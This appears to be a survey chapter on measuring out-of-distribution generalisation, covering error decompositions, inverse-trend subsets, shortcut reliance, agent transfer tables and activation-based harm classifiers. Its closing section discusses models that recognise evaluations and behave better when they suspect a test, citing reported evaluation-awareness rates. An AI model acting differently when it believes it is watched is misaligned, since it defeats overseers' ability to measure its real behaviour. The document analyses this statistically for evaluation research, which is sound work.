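Galstyan and colleagues applied the split to their own version of Coloured MNIST, which has three digits and five environments. They gave each digit a new random colour in each environment, so colour identifies the digit perfectly within an environment but is unfamiliar in a new one. The usual version has the same two colours in every environment.

For most training methods, the first two terms were close to zero, yet the error in an unseen environment was usually above 80%, compared with 67% for guessing among three digits. The features still separated the digits in the new colours, so almost all of the error came from the last two terms. In a new environment, a network that follows colour makes, in effect, only three decisions, which may be why its error can be far worse than chance.

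A method that penalises features carrying information about the environment did much better, with 9% error in both training and test environments at a suitable penalty strength. At a tenth of that strength, the error stayed above 70% throughout training, but its main causes changed. At first it came mainly from the network's failure to fit the training data, and later from the other three terms. Held-out accuracy alone would have shown little of this change.

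On Camelyon17, inseparable classes were the largest source of held-out error for the networks that performed well. Ordinary training gradually made images from different hospitals harder to tell apart by their features, which is what many specialised methods try to achieve. At the same time, the features became worse at separating tumours from healthy tissue at unseen hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues leave open whether one change causes the other.

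They then tried keeping the features fixed. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, froze it and trained only a new head on the tumour images. These are the errors at the two unseen hospitals:

| | Hospital for choosing models | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained from random weights | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| Frozen features, head trained with a penalty on large weights | 13.8% | 7.7% |
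| Frozen features, head trained without the penalty | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Frozen features, estimated best head | 12.3% | 6.2% |

The test error fell from 28.7% to 7.0%, but the two networks differ in more than freezing. The first has 121 layers and no pretraining, while the second has 50 layers and was pretrained. Separating the effect of freezing would require a third network with the same design and pretraining as the second, but with all its weights fine-tuned. With frozen features, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation did not help, giving test errors of 7.8% and 8.1%.

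The terms in the table are only rough estimates. At the first hospital, the head estimated to be best has a higher error than one found in training, which would make the missed-head term −2.6 points. Galstyan and colleagues explain that their fitting procedure may not find the true optimum. Differences of two or three points between terms therefore mean little.

A diagnosis of a model's error at one unseen hospital may not apply to another. Across the Camelyon17 models, Galstyan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between accuracy at the two unseen hospitals. On the coloured digits, the correlation between accuracy in the two unseen environments ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the training method.

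More recent networks pretrained on tissue images still have this problem. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found that their features carry information about the institution and that their performance drops at other institutions. The presence of this information alone does not prove that it causes the drop, because the frozen features in the table also distinguished the hospitals well. *PRISM* (2026) transferred eight such networks between pairs of Camelyon17 hospitals and found that how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies depended mostly on the test hospital.

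### Harder inputs or a changed relation to the label

Another method splits the error by changes in the data instead of by the network's layers. Accuracy can fall because the new hospital has a larger share of difficult images, or because similar images have different diagnoses there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) measures how much each contributes.

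To isolate a changed relation, they compare the model's error on the same inputs in both places. This is possible only for inputs that occur in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the distributions of inputs in training and at the new hospital, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either place. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ in training and at the new hospital. The increase in error is then

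$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_s[R_P]-\mathbb E_p[R_P]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_s[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_s[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}} .$$

For an invented example, suppose that the X-rays differ only in whether the patient was standing or in bed:

| | Share in training | Share at hospital R | Error in training | Error at hospital R |
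|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 80% | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| In bed | 20% | 80% | 25% | 42% |

Overall error is 9% in training and 36% at R, a rise of 27 points. The shared distribution gives each position half the weight. Under this distribution, error is 15% with the training hospitals' error rates and 27% with R's. The three terms are therefore 6 points (from 9% to 15%), 12 points (from 15% to 27%) and 9 points (from 27% to 36%).

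With real images, $p$ and $q$ are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell which environment an input came from, and give more weight to the inputs whose environment it cannot identify. They tested the method on a model that predicts employment from US census records. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The changed relation accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about one point. The other two terms were 0.8 and 1.4 points.

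Cai and colleagues knew the cause here because they had left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same inputs have different chances of being employed in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The split therefore depends on which inputs are included, since the difference in education counts as a change in the inputs if education is one of them, and otherwise as a change in the relation between the inputs and employment.

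Each term has a different remedy. If hard but familiar inputs have become more common, reweighting the training data may help. If inputs are rare or new, the model needs more examples of that kind. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, it needs new labels or additional input variables. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the split to language models that imitate consumers in surveys. Reweighting can correct an excess of young shoppers in the simulated panel, but it can't correct simulated answers that differ from those of real young shoppers.

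Two models with similar drops can have different problems. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training on the FMoW satellite images with DANN, a method that uses unlabelled images from the later period to learn features that look alike in both periods. They applied the split to each network's features instead of the raw images:

| Source of the accuracy drop (points) | Ordinary training | DANN |
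|---|---|---|
| More of the hard, familiar features | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation between features and label | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or new features | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the features from the two periods more alike, but their relation to the label was no longer the same in both. This reduced one part of the drop and increased another by almost as much.

The method fails when the two sets of inputs do not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relation is not well defined in that case. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) describes a related error in methods that exchange models between environments. A model may do badly only because the inputs are unfamiliar, and this looks like a changed relation. If every scanner leaves a distinctive mark on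 its images, a classifier could identify the environment of almost every X-ray, and the shared distribution would depend on a few unusual images.

A coarser description, such as the patient's position, gives more overlap but mixes the causes. If images taken in bed are blurrier at R, the extra errors count towards the changed relation even if R's doctors diagnose pneumonia the same way as doctors elsewhere.

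Cai and colleagues note that their split does not apply directly to a worst-group figure, but a researcher can still compare the training hospitals with R alone, as in the example. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the two-way split to search for subgroups with large losses. A domain expert has to decide beforehand how large a subgroup and a loss must be to matter.

### Subsets in which better models do worse

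The splits so far explain one model's error. With many models, a researcher can also search for held-out examples on which accuracy on the line reverses, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen and colleagues, introduces a method for this search called OODSelect.

They first record which of the $d$ held-out examples each model classifies correctly. Each example $j$ then gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

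$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}),\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{out}})\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j}s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen value $S$. The method changes only which examples are selected, while the models and their in-distribution accuracies stay the same.

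With enough freedom, such a search could find a reversed trend in pure noise. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to tune the search and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The table shows the largest subset for each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Held-out set | Size | Subset | Correlation, full set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
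|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
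| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four image collections and tested on a fifth. On a subset containing more than three quarters of the held-out images, models with higher training-environment accuracy tended to have lower held-out accuracy, although the trend across the whole fifth collection was strongly positive. In PACS, the subset with an inverse trend contained only 6% of the sketches, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that such a small subset may not be informative.

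They also report that rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outlying models, lead to the same conclusions. This holds for chest X-rays but not for every row. In PACS and at hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may be causing the inverse trend. The two Camelyon17 hospitals here have far more images than the ones WILDS holds out, which have 34,904 and 85,054. The strong overall trends therefore do not contradict Miller and colleagues, who found no linear trend.

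Salaudeen and colleagues compared OODSelect with two controls. In random subsets of the chest X-rays, the correlation stayed positive, at 0.84 for 55,000 images. The second control used the images that the models most often got wrong, to check whether OODSelect merely finds difficult or mislabelled ones. For up to 1,000 of these images, the correlation was exactly zero, presumably because hardly any model got any of them right. For 7,500 images, it was −0.44, against −0.98 for OODSelect. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the OODSelect result, but selecting difficult images, unlike selecting random ones, also made the correlation negative.

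### Whether an inverse subset proves a shortcut

The reversal is more than chance, because test models that played no part in the selection make similar errors on the same images. For chest X-rays, the result also held, though more weakly, when the selection models and the test models had different types of architecture. These results do not identify the cause, because the search chose the images by how models performed on them.

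Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are two classes and some images are mislabeled. A model that classifies 80% of these images correctly gets a measured accuracy of 20% on them, and one that classifies 95% correctly gets 5%. The better model scores lower on these images even if it uses no shortcut. Different diagnostic criteria could have the same effect, and the chest X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines.

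The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Take 10,000 invented images and two models:

| Images | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 easy ones | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 on which the stronger model is better | 40% | 90% |
| 1,000 on which the stronger model is worse | 60% | 40% |
| All 10,000 | 84% | 92% |
| Easy ones plus the last 1,000 | 95% | 92.5% |

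The last row covers 80% of the images and shows an inverse trend, but the stronger model does worse on only 10% of them. The easy images make the subset larger without changing the direction of the trend. Likewise, an inverse trend in 55,000 X-rays does not mean that better models harm 55,000 patients. To judge the harm, a researcher would also need to know how much accuracy falls.

Some evidence suggests that the models learned something harmful from the training data. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that link images and text, without training them specifically on these tasks. For these models, the correlation on the selected subsets was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels were the whole explanation, better image-text models should have done worse on the subsets too. However, the models trained on these tasks may have learned the training hospitals' diagnostic criteria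 instead of a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues add that the image-text models may have seen the datasets before.

The selected X-rays also differ from the rest in the patients' sex and race, in medical devices and in some diagnoses. For example, a residual category of pleural conditions applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. These differences suggest what to test next but are too small to explain the reversal. Changing the suspected feature while leaving the disease unchanged would give stronger evidence, as would predicting which new patients the better models will get wrong.

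The claim about the overall trend also became more cautious. An earlier abstract described accuracy on the line as "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the conference version, Salaudeen and colleagues say it "can be" one.

### Comparing held-out scores with measured shortcut use

If researchers already know the shortcuts, they can measure how much each model uses them and check whether held-out accuracy ranks the models the same way. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, 2025) did this for models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text. They took ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset and compared them on five other datasets.

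They looked at five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each one, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot. The relative drop in a model's accuracy from the first group to the second measures its reliance on the shortcut. The table compares the ranking of models by accuracy on each dataset with their ranking by low average shortcut use. The last column shows how much a new model relied on the same shortcuts after training on that dataset:

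| Dataset | Rank correlation with low shortcut use | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A rank correlation of 0.70 means that about 85% of model pairs are in the same order on both lists. A correlation of 0.09 means that about 55% are, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy on two of the five held-out datasets was therefore a much worse indicator of shortcut use than in-distribution accuracy. One model had the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average shortcut reliance was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the least reliant model.

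With only ten models, a rank correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The correlations for the top four datasets are therefore too close to rank, and those for the bottom two are consistent with no relation. The comparison also favours SQuAD, because Štefánik and colleagues measured accuracy on SQuAD and the use of shortcuts on the same validation questions.

A shortcut that also works in the held-out data can go unnoticed, as with the chest tubes. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD itself. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA has the highest correlation in the table. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, such as markers between sections of text, matters more. Accuracy on those datasets may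 mainly reflect how well a model handles the format.

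## Language models and agents tested in environments they were not trained in

The question-answering models in the last comparison choose one answer per question. A language model can also act as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal, such as finding a certain lamp in a web shop and buying it. An environment is then a task world with its own rules, such as the shop or a puzzle game. Success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes, takes the place of accuracy, and new tasks in the same world take the place of fresh examples.

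### The starting score

A language model can often complete some tasks in an environment before any training there, so its success rate after training mixes what it could already do with what the training changed. Write $\Delta_T$ for the change in average success rate in the training environments and $\Delta_H$ for the change in the held-out ones. Then

$$\text{gap after training}=\text{gap before training}+\Delta_T-\Delta_H .$$

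Suppose an agent completes 20% of tasks in every environment before training. Afterwards it completes 80% in the training environment and still 20% elsewhere. The gap between environments is now 60 points, although training did not lower the score in any environment. If the score elsewhere had fallen to 10%, the gap would be 70 points, which looks much the same. To distinguish the two cases, plot the training-environment score on the horizontal axis and the score elsewhere on the vertical axis, with an arrow from the scores before training to the scores after. The arrow is level in the first case, from (20, 20) to (80, 20), and slopes down in the second, from (20, 20) to (80, 10).

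### Training in one environment and testing in the rest

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in the others. They used four text-based environments:

- **WebShop**, a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a request;
- **Sokoban**, a puzzle in which it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck;
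- **ALFWorld**, household tasks such as fetching and heating food;
- **SciWorld**, experiments in a simulated laboratory, with more tools and possible actions than ALFWorld.

The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm makes the actions from attempts with above-average reward more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns almost nothing. The original model had a success rate near zero in WebShop and SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two better starting points. They trained one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other, the "warmed-up" model, on example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. By the strict definition, only Sokoban is held out for the warmed-up model, because that model had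 already trained on data from the other three environments.

These are the warmed-up model's success rates before and after 150 steps of training, averaged over the last four checkpoints and three random seeds:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
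| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, by 1.9 to 8.0 points. These losses are small compared with the gains of 20 to 61 points in the training environments. After training in ALFWorld, the gap between the ALFWorld score and the average of the other three environments is 66 points, and losses in those three account for only 6.7 points of it.

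Raw average scores in held-out environments rank the training environments wrongly. The agent trained in ALFWorld averages 16.8% elsewhere and the one trained in WebShop averages 13.3%, but the second average excludes WebShop, which had the highest score before training. Compared with scores before training, training in ALFWorld lowered held-out scores by 6.7 points on average, and training in WebShop lowered them by 4.7. The minimum is no better a guide, because three of the four agents have their lowest held-out score in Sokoban, which was also the hardest environment before training.

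The warm-up limited the drop in WebShop success after training in Sokoban, but it made the model lose accuracy in Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, after training in other environments. When the model without the warm-up trained in Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the warmed-up model's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop slightly raised the Sokoban score of the model without the warm-up, from 12.5% to 14.0% and 12.8% respectively, but lowered the warmed-up model's by four to five points.

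### What predicted the losses

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environment that correlate with small losses in other environments, and settled on two. The first is the amount of information in each state, measured by the number of characters in its description. The second is the difficulty of planning, measured by the number of steps per attempt, where a failed attempt counts as 50 steps.

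| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Mean change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Neither property alone puts the four environments in the right order, and with two properties and only four environments, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. Liu and colleagues themselves call the evidence indicative. The step count also depends heavily on how often the model fails at the start. Across all four environments, a lower starting score went with a higher step count. It is more certain that resemblance to the test environment did not predict transfer, because the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved more skill in SciWorld than the similar-looking ALFWorld did.

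A rival explanation is that an agent forgets more the more it learns. Ranking the training environments by gain, from 20.2 points in SciWorld to 60.6 in ALFWorld, gives nearly the same order as ranking them by loss elsewhere. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The mean loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, which is less than the loss after training in ALFWorld and the same as the loss after training in WebShop, where the gain was only 28.7 points. In SciWorld, longer training doubled the gain and raised the mean loss from 2.2 to 4.0 points. The loss therefore depends on both the choice of environment and the amount of training.

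Changing one property of an environment gives better evidence of that property's effect than comparing four environments. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the state in half of the training attempts. Across both starting models and three training environments, 11 of 15 held-out scores were higher than after training without the added text, three were lower and one was the same. Only one of the 15 ended above its starting score, so the added text mostly limited losses. It might work by making training more varied rather than by giving the agent more to read.

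In a last experiment, the warmed-up model gained 60.7 points in Sokoban, the training environment, when trained without written step-by-step reasoning, compared with 35.7 points when trained with it. But the model trained without reasoning did worse in all three other environments, scoring 9.2% instead of 20.0% in ALFWorld, for example. Choosing between the two by their Sokoban scores would therefore mean picking the one that does worse elsewhere. Part of the difference may have existed before training, because the model trained without reasoning was also tested without it.

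### Transfer tables in Gym-V

A transfer table has one row for each training environment and one column for each test environment. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, present two of them for models that see each task as an image. Gym-V is a collection of 179 visual environments that generate new tasks automatically. For the first table, they trained a model on all environments in one category except two, and tested it on the two reserved environments from each of six categories. Even the scores in the model's own category therefore come from environments it had not trained in. The table gives the starting scores and the changes in points:

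| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
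| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Of the 30 changes in other categories, 25 are gains. Three of the five losses, including the two largest, follow training on geometry. Meng and colleagues suggest that the answer to many geometry tasks is a single quantity that a model can read off the picture, so the model learns to look and answer, while algorithmic tasks need step-by-step simulation. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they do not discuss the largest loss, 3.4 points on puzzles.

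They also rank the categories by adding up the gains in each row, which puts cognition first and geometry last. That sum includes the gain in the category the model was trained on and ignores losses. If one counts only the other categories and includes losses, algorithmic tasks come first, cognition drops to fifth of six, and geometry is still last. This second count puts cognition at a disadvantage, because cognition scores rise strongly after almost any training, and the count excludes those scores for the model trained on cognition.

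Some of the gains may have little to do with the skills the categories are named after. Training on puzzles or algorithmic tasks raised logic scores slightly more than training on logic did, perhaps because the model learned something general, such as giving its answer in the required form. Low starting scores also keep the table from showing much forgetting, because a model that scores 1.2 on graphs can lose at most 1.2 points there.

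For the second table, Meng and colleagues trained on one of four games and tested on all four. Scores in the other games rose in 11 of 12 cases. The gains were largest in FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Its score rose from 0.3 to between 26.0 and 45.3 after training on other games. No other game gained more than ten points this way. The only score that fell was in 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, where training on FrozenLake lowered the score from 0.2 to −2.5. The scores are based on rewards, which can be negative. Meng and colleagues think that FrozenLake teaches cautious local moves, while 2048 requires rearranging the whole board.

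Sokoban appears in both studies, with opposite results. In Gym-V, training on other games raised the Sokoban score from 5.5 to between 12.5 and 15.1. In the other study, training in other environments lowered the warmed-up Llama model's score from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. The studies used different models and different versions of the game, and one possible explanation is that the Gym-V model had little skill to lose. Losses measured on an eight-billion-parameter model also may not carry over to stronger models. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls that model a step change in solving novel environments.

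### Whether success on one held-out set predicts success on another

Many papers on language models test generalisation on a single held-out dataset. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a good result on one such set predicts a good result on another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on seven others.

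Simply correlating the scores on two held-out sets would say little, because both tend to rise as the model gets better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues therefore remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy first. For each held-out set $d$, they fit a smooth curve $f^d$ that predicts the accuracy on $d$ of the checkpoint at step $t$ from its in-distribution accuracy $s_t^{\text{in}}$. They then correlate what the curves leave unexplained:

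$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d\big(s_t^{\text{in}}\big),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big).$$

If the curves predict 70% accuracy on one held-out set and 60% on another, and the checkpoint scores 74% and 57%, the residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. The residual is close to what Miller and colleagues call effective robustness. Comparing residuals across held-out sets tests whether a model that scores higher than predicted on one set also does so on others.

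The correlations followed no general pattern. The same two held-out sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. Some of this variation may be noise, because the OPT models scored close to chance (50%) on several sets, and residuals around chance carry little information. Neighbouring checkpoints are also not independent.

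The plain accuracies make the danger of a single test set easier to see. These are the largest models of each family after training on the dataset SNLI:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
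| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |
| Held-out average | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Held-out worst | 49.7% | 60.7% |

OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 is 22 points ahead on WNLI, so a paper that tested on only one of these datasets could favor either model. Using all seven datasets is better, but their average does not estimate the result on the next dataset. Researchers built three of the seven to defeat models, so the seven are not a random sample and the 1/(n+1) limit does not apply.

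### Classifiers that read a model's activations

A classifier can also work on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads a text. Developers use such classifiers to detect toxic statements or harmful requests. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose one called CARE that separates what all environments share from what is particular to each. For activations $h$ of a text from environment $z$, its score is

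$$c=\hat w_0^{\top}h+\hat w_z^{\top}h+b ,$$

where the direction $\hat w_0$ is common to all environments, $\hat w_z$ belongs to environment $z$ and is perpendicular to $\hat w_0$, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "toxic". In a new environment there is no $\hat w_z$, so the classifier uses the shared part alone.

For toxicity, the environments were the groups of people that the statements were about. Karlekar and colleagues trained on eight groups and tested on five others: Jewish people, Latinos, people with mental disabilities, Muslims and Native Americans. They tested two layers of GPT-2 and one layer of Ministral-3B. The shared part of CARE had the highest average accuracy on all three layers, ahead of ordinary training, group DRO, V-REx and invariant risk minimisation. It also had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 15 combinations of group and layer.

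The 15 cases are far from independent, because they cover only five groups and two of the three settings use the same language model. Coming first most often doesn't guarantee the highest worst-group accuracy, because the four exceptions could include the hardest group. Three of the five test groups are also close to groups used in training, namely Mexicans, people with physical disabilities and people from the Middle East.

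A second experiment, on detecting harmful requests, separates the effect of a new environment from the effect of new proportions. In training, 95% of harmful requests used tricks such as role-play and 95% of harmless ones were direct, so the style of a request was a shortcut. The table shows accuracy with the model Gemma-2B on requests with the training mix, on requests from the same dataset with style unrelated to harm, and on WildGuard, a new dataset with equal numbers of each style:

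| Classifier | Training mix | Style unrelated to harm | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, shared part | 91.0% | 86.8% | 79.7% |
| CARE, both parts | 96.7% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Ordinary training | 94.5% | 70.8% | 65.7% |

The classifier with the highest accuracy on the training mix has the lowest accuracy on the new dataset, and vice versa. In the last three rows, accuracy falls by 23 to 26 points when the mix changes, and by only about five more on the new dataset. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would blame the new dataset for a loss that mostly occurs within the old one. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the shared part of CARE beat the best other method on the new dataset by only three to four points.

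### Unknown pretraining data

In all these studies, "held out" means excluded from the last stage of training. The data used in earlier stages is often unknown. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists training data among the details that Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A test set that was on the web may have been in the earlier training text, much as the captioned web pictures used to pretrain CLIP already included sketches.

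OLMo2's training data are public, but Boglioni and colleagues found it harder than expected to search them for the test sets. They also tried two methods of detecting memorisation from a model's behaviour. The results were inconclusive in most cases, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright.

Release dates can help show whether a model was trained on the test data. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and the toxicity dataset appeared in 2022, so GPT-2 cannot have been trained on the dataset's statements, but Ministral-3B may have been. Both models were surely trained on other text about all five "unseen" groups. When tasks are generated automatically, as in Gym-V, a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer to a particular puzzle, but its training data may still have included advice on how to play Sokoban.

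The score before training is also useful here because it already includes the effect of what the model knew. If the score in a held-out environment rises from 20% to 30% after training, prior knowledge alone does not explain the gain. But training may have taught the model to make better use of something it had read about that environment, and the gain would then be smaller in an environment it had read nothing about.

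### Models that recognise a test

Test environments may also differ from deployment in ways a capable model can notice. A simulated company with invented employees and a conveniently placed password may look like a test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores in held-out environments will be higher than they would be in deployment. Adding test environments does not help if the model recognises those too, because they all share a feature that deployment lacks.

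OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on the model's safety tests. In a September 9 revision, OpenAI says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also clarifies which tests it constructed after training, which is relevant to whether they were held out. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

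How recognition affects a test score depends on how it changes the model's behaviour. Normally, if a model has no failures in 100 independent cases, its failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If the model recognised 41 of the cases and would have behaved well in those regardless, only 59 are informative, and the limit rises to about 5%. Under the same assumption, an observed failure rate of 10% would correspond to about 17% among unrecognised cases.

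Both corrections assume that whether a model recognises a case as a test is unrelated to how tempting the case is. If the most tempting cases are the easiest to recognise, as they may be, the remaining 59 cases would provide little evidence of how the model behaves in them. Recognition may also leave behaviour unchanged, in which case no correction is needed. Comparing behaviour in recognised and unrecognised cases gives some indication of whether recognition changes behaviour, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.
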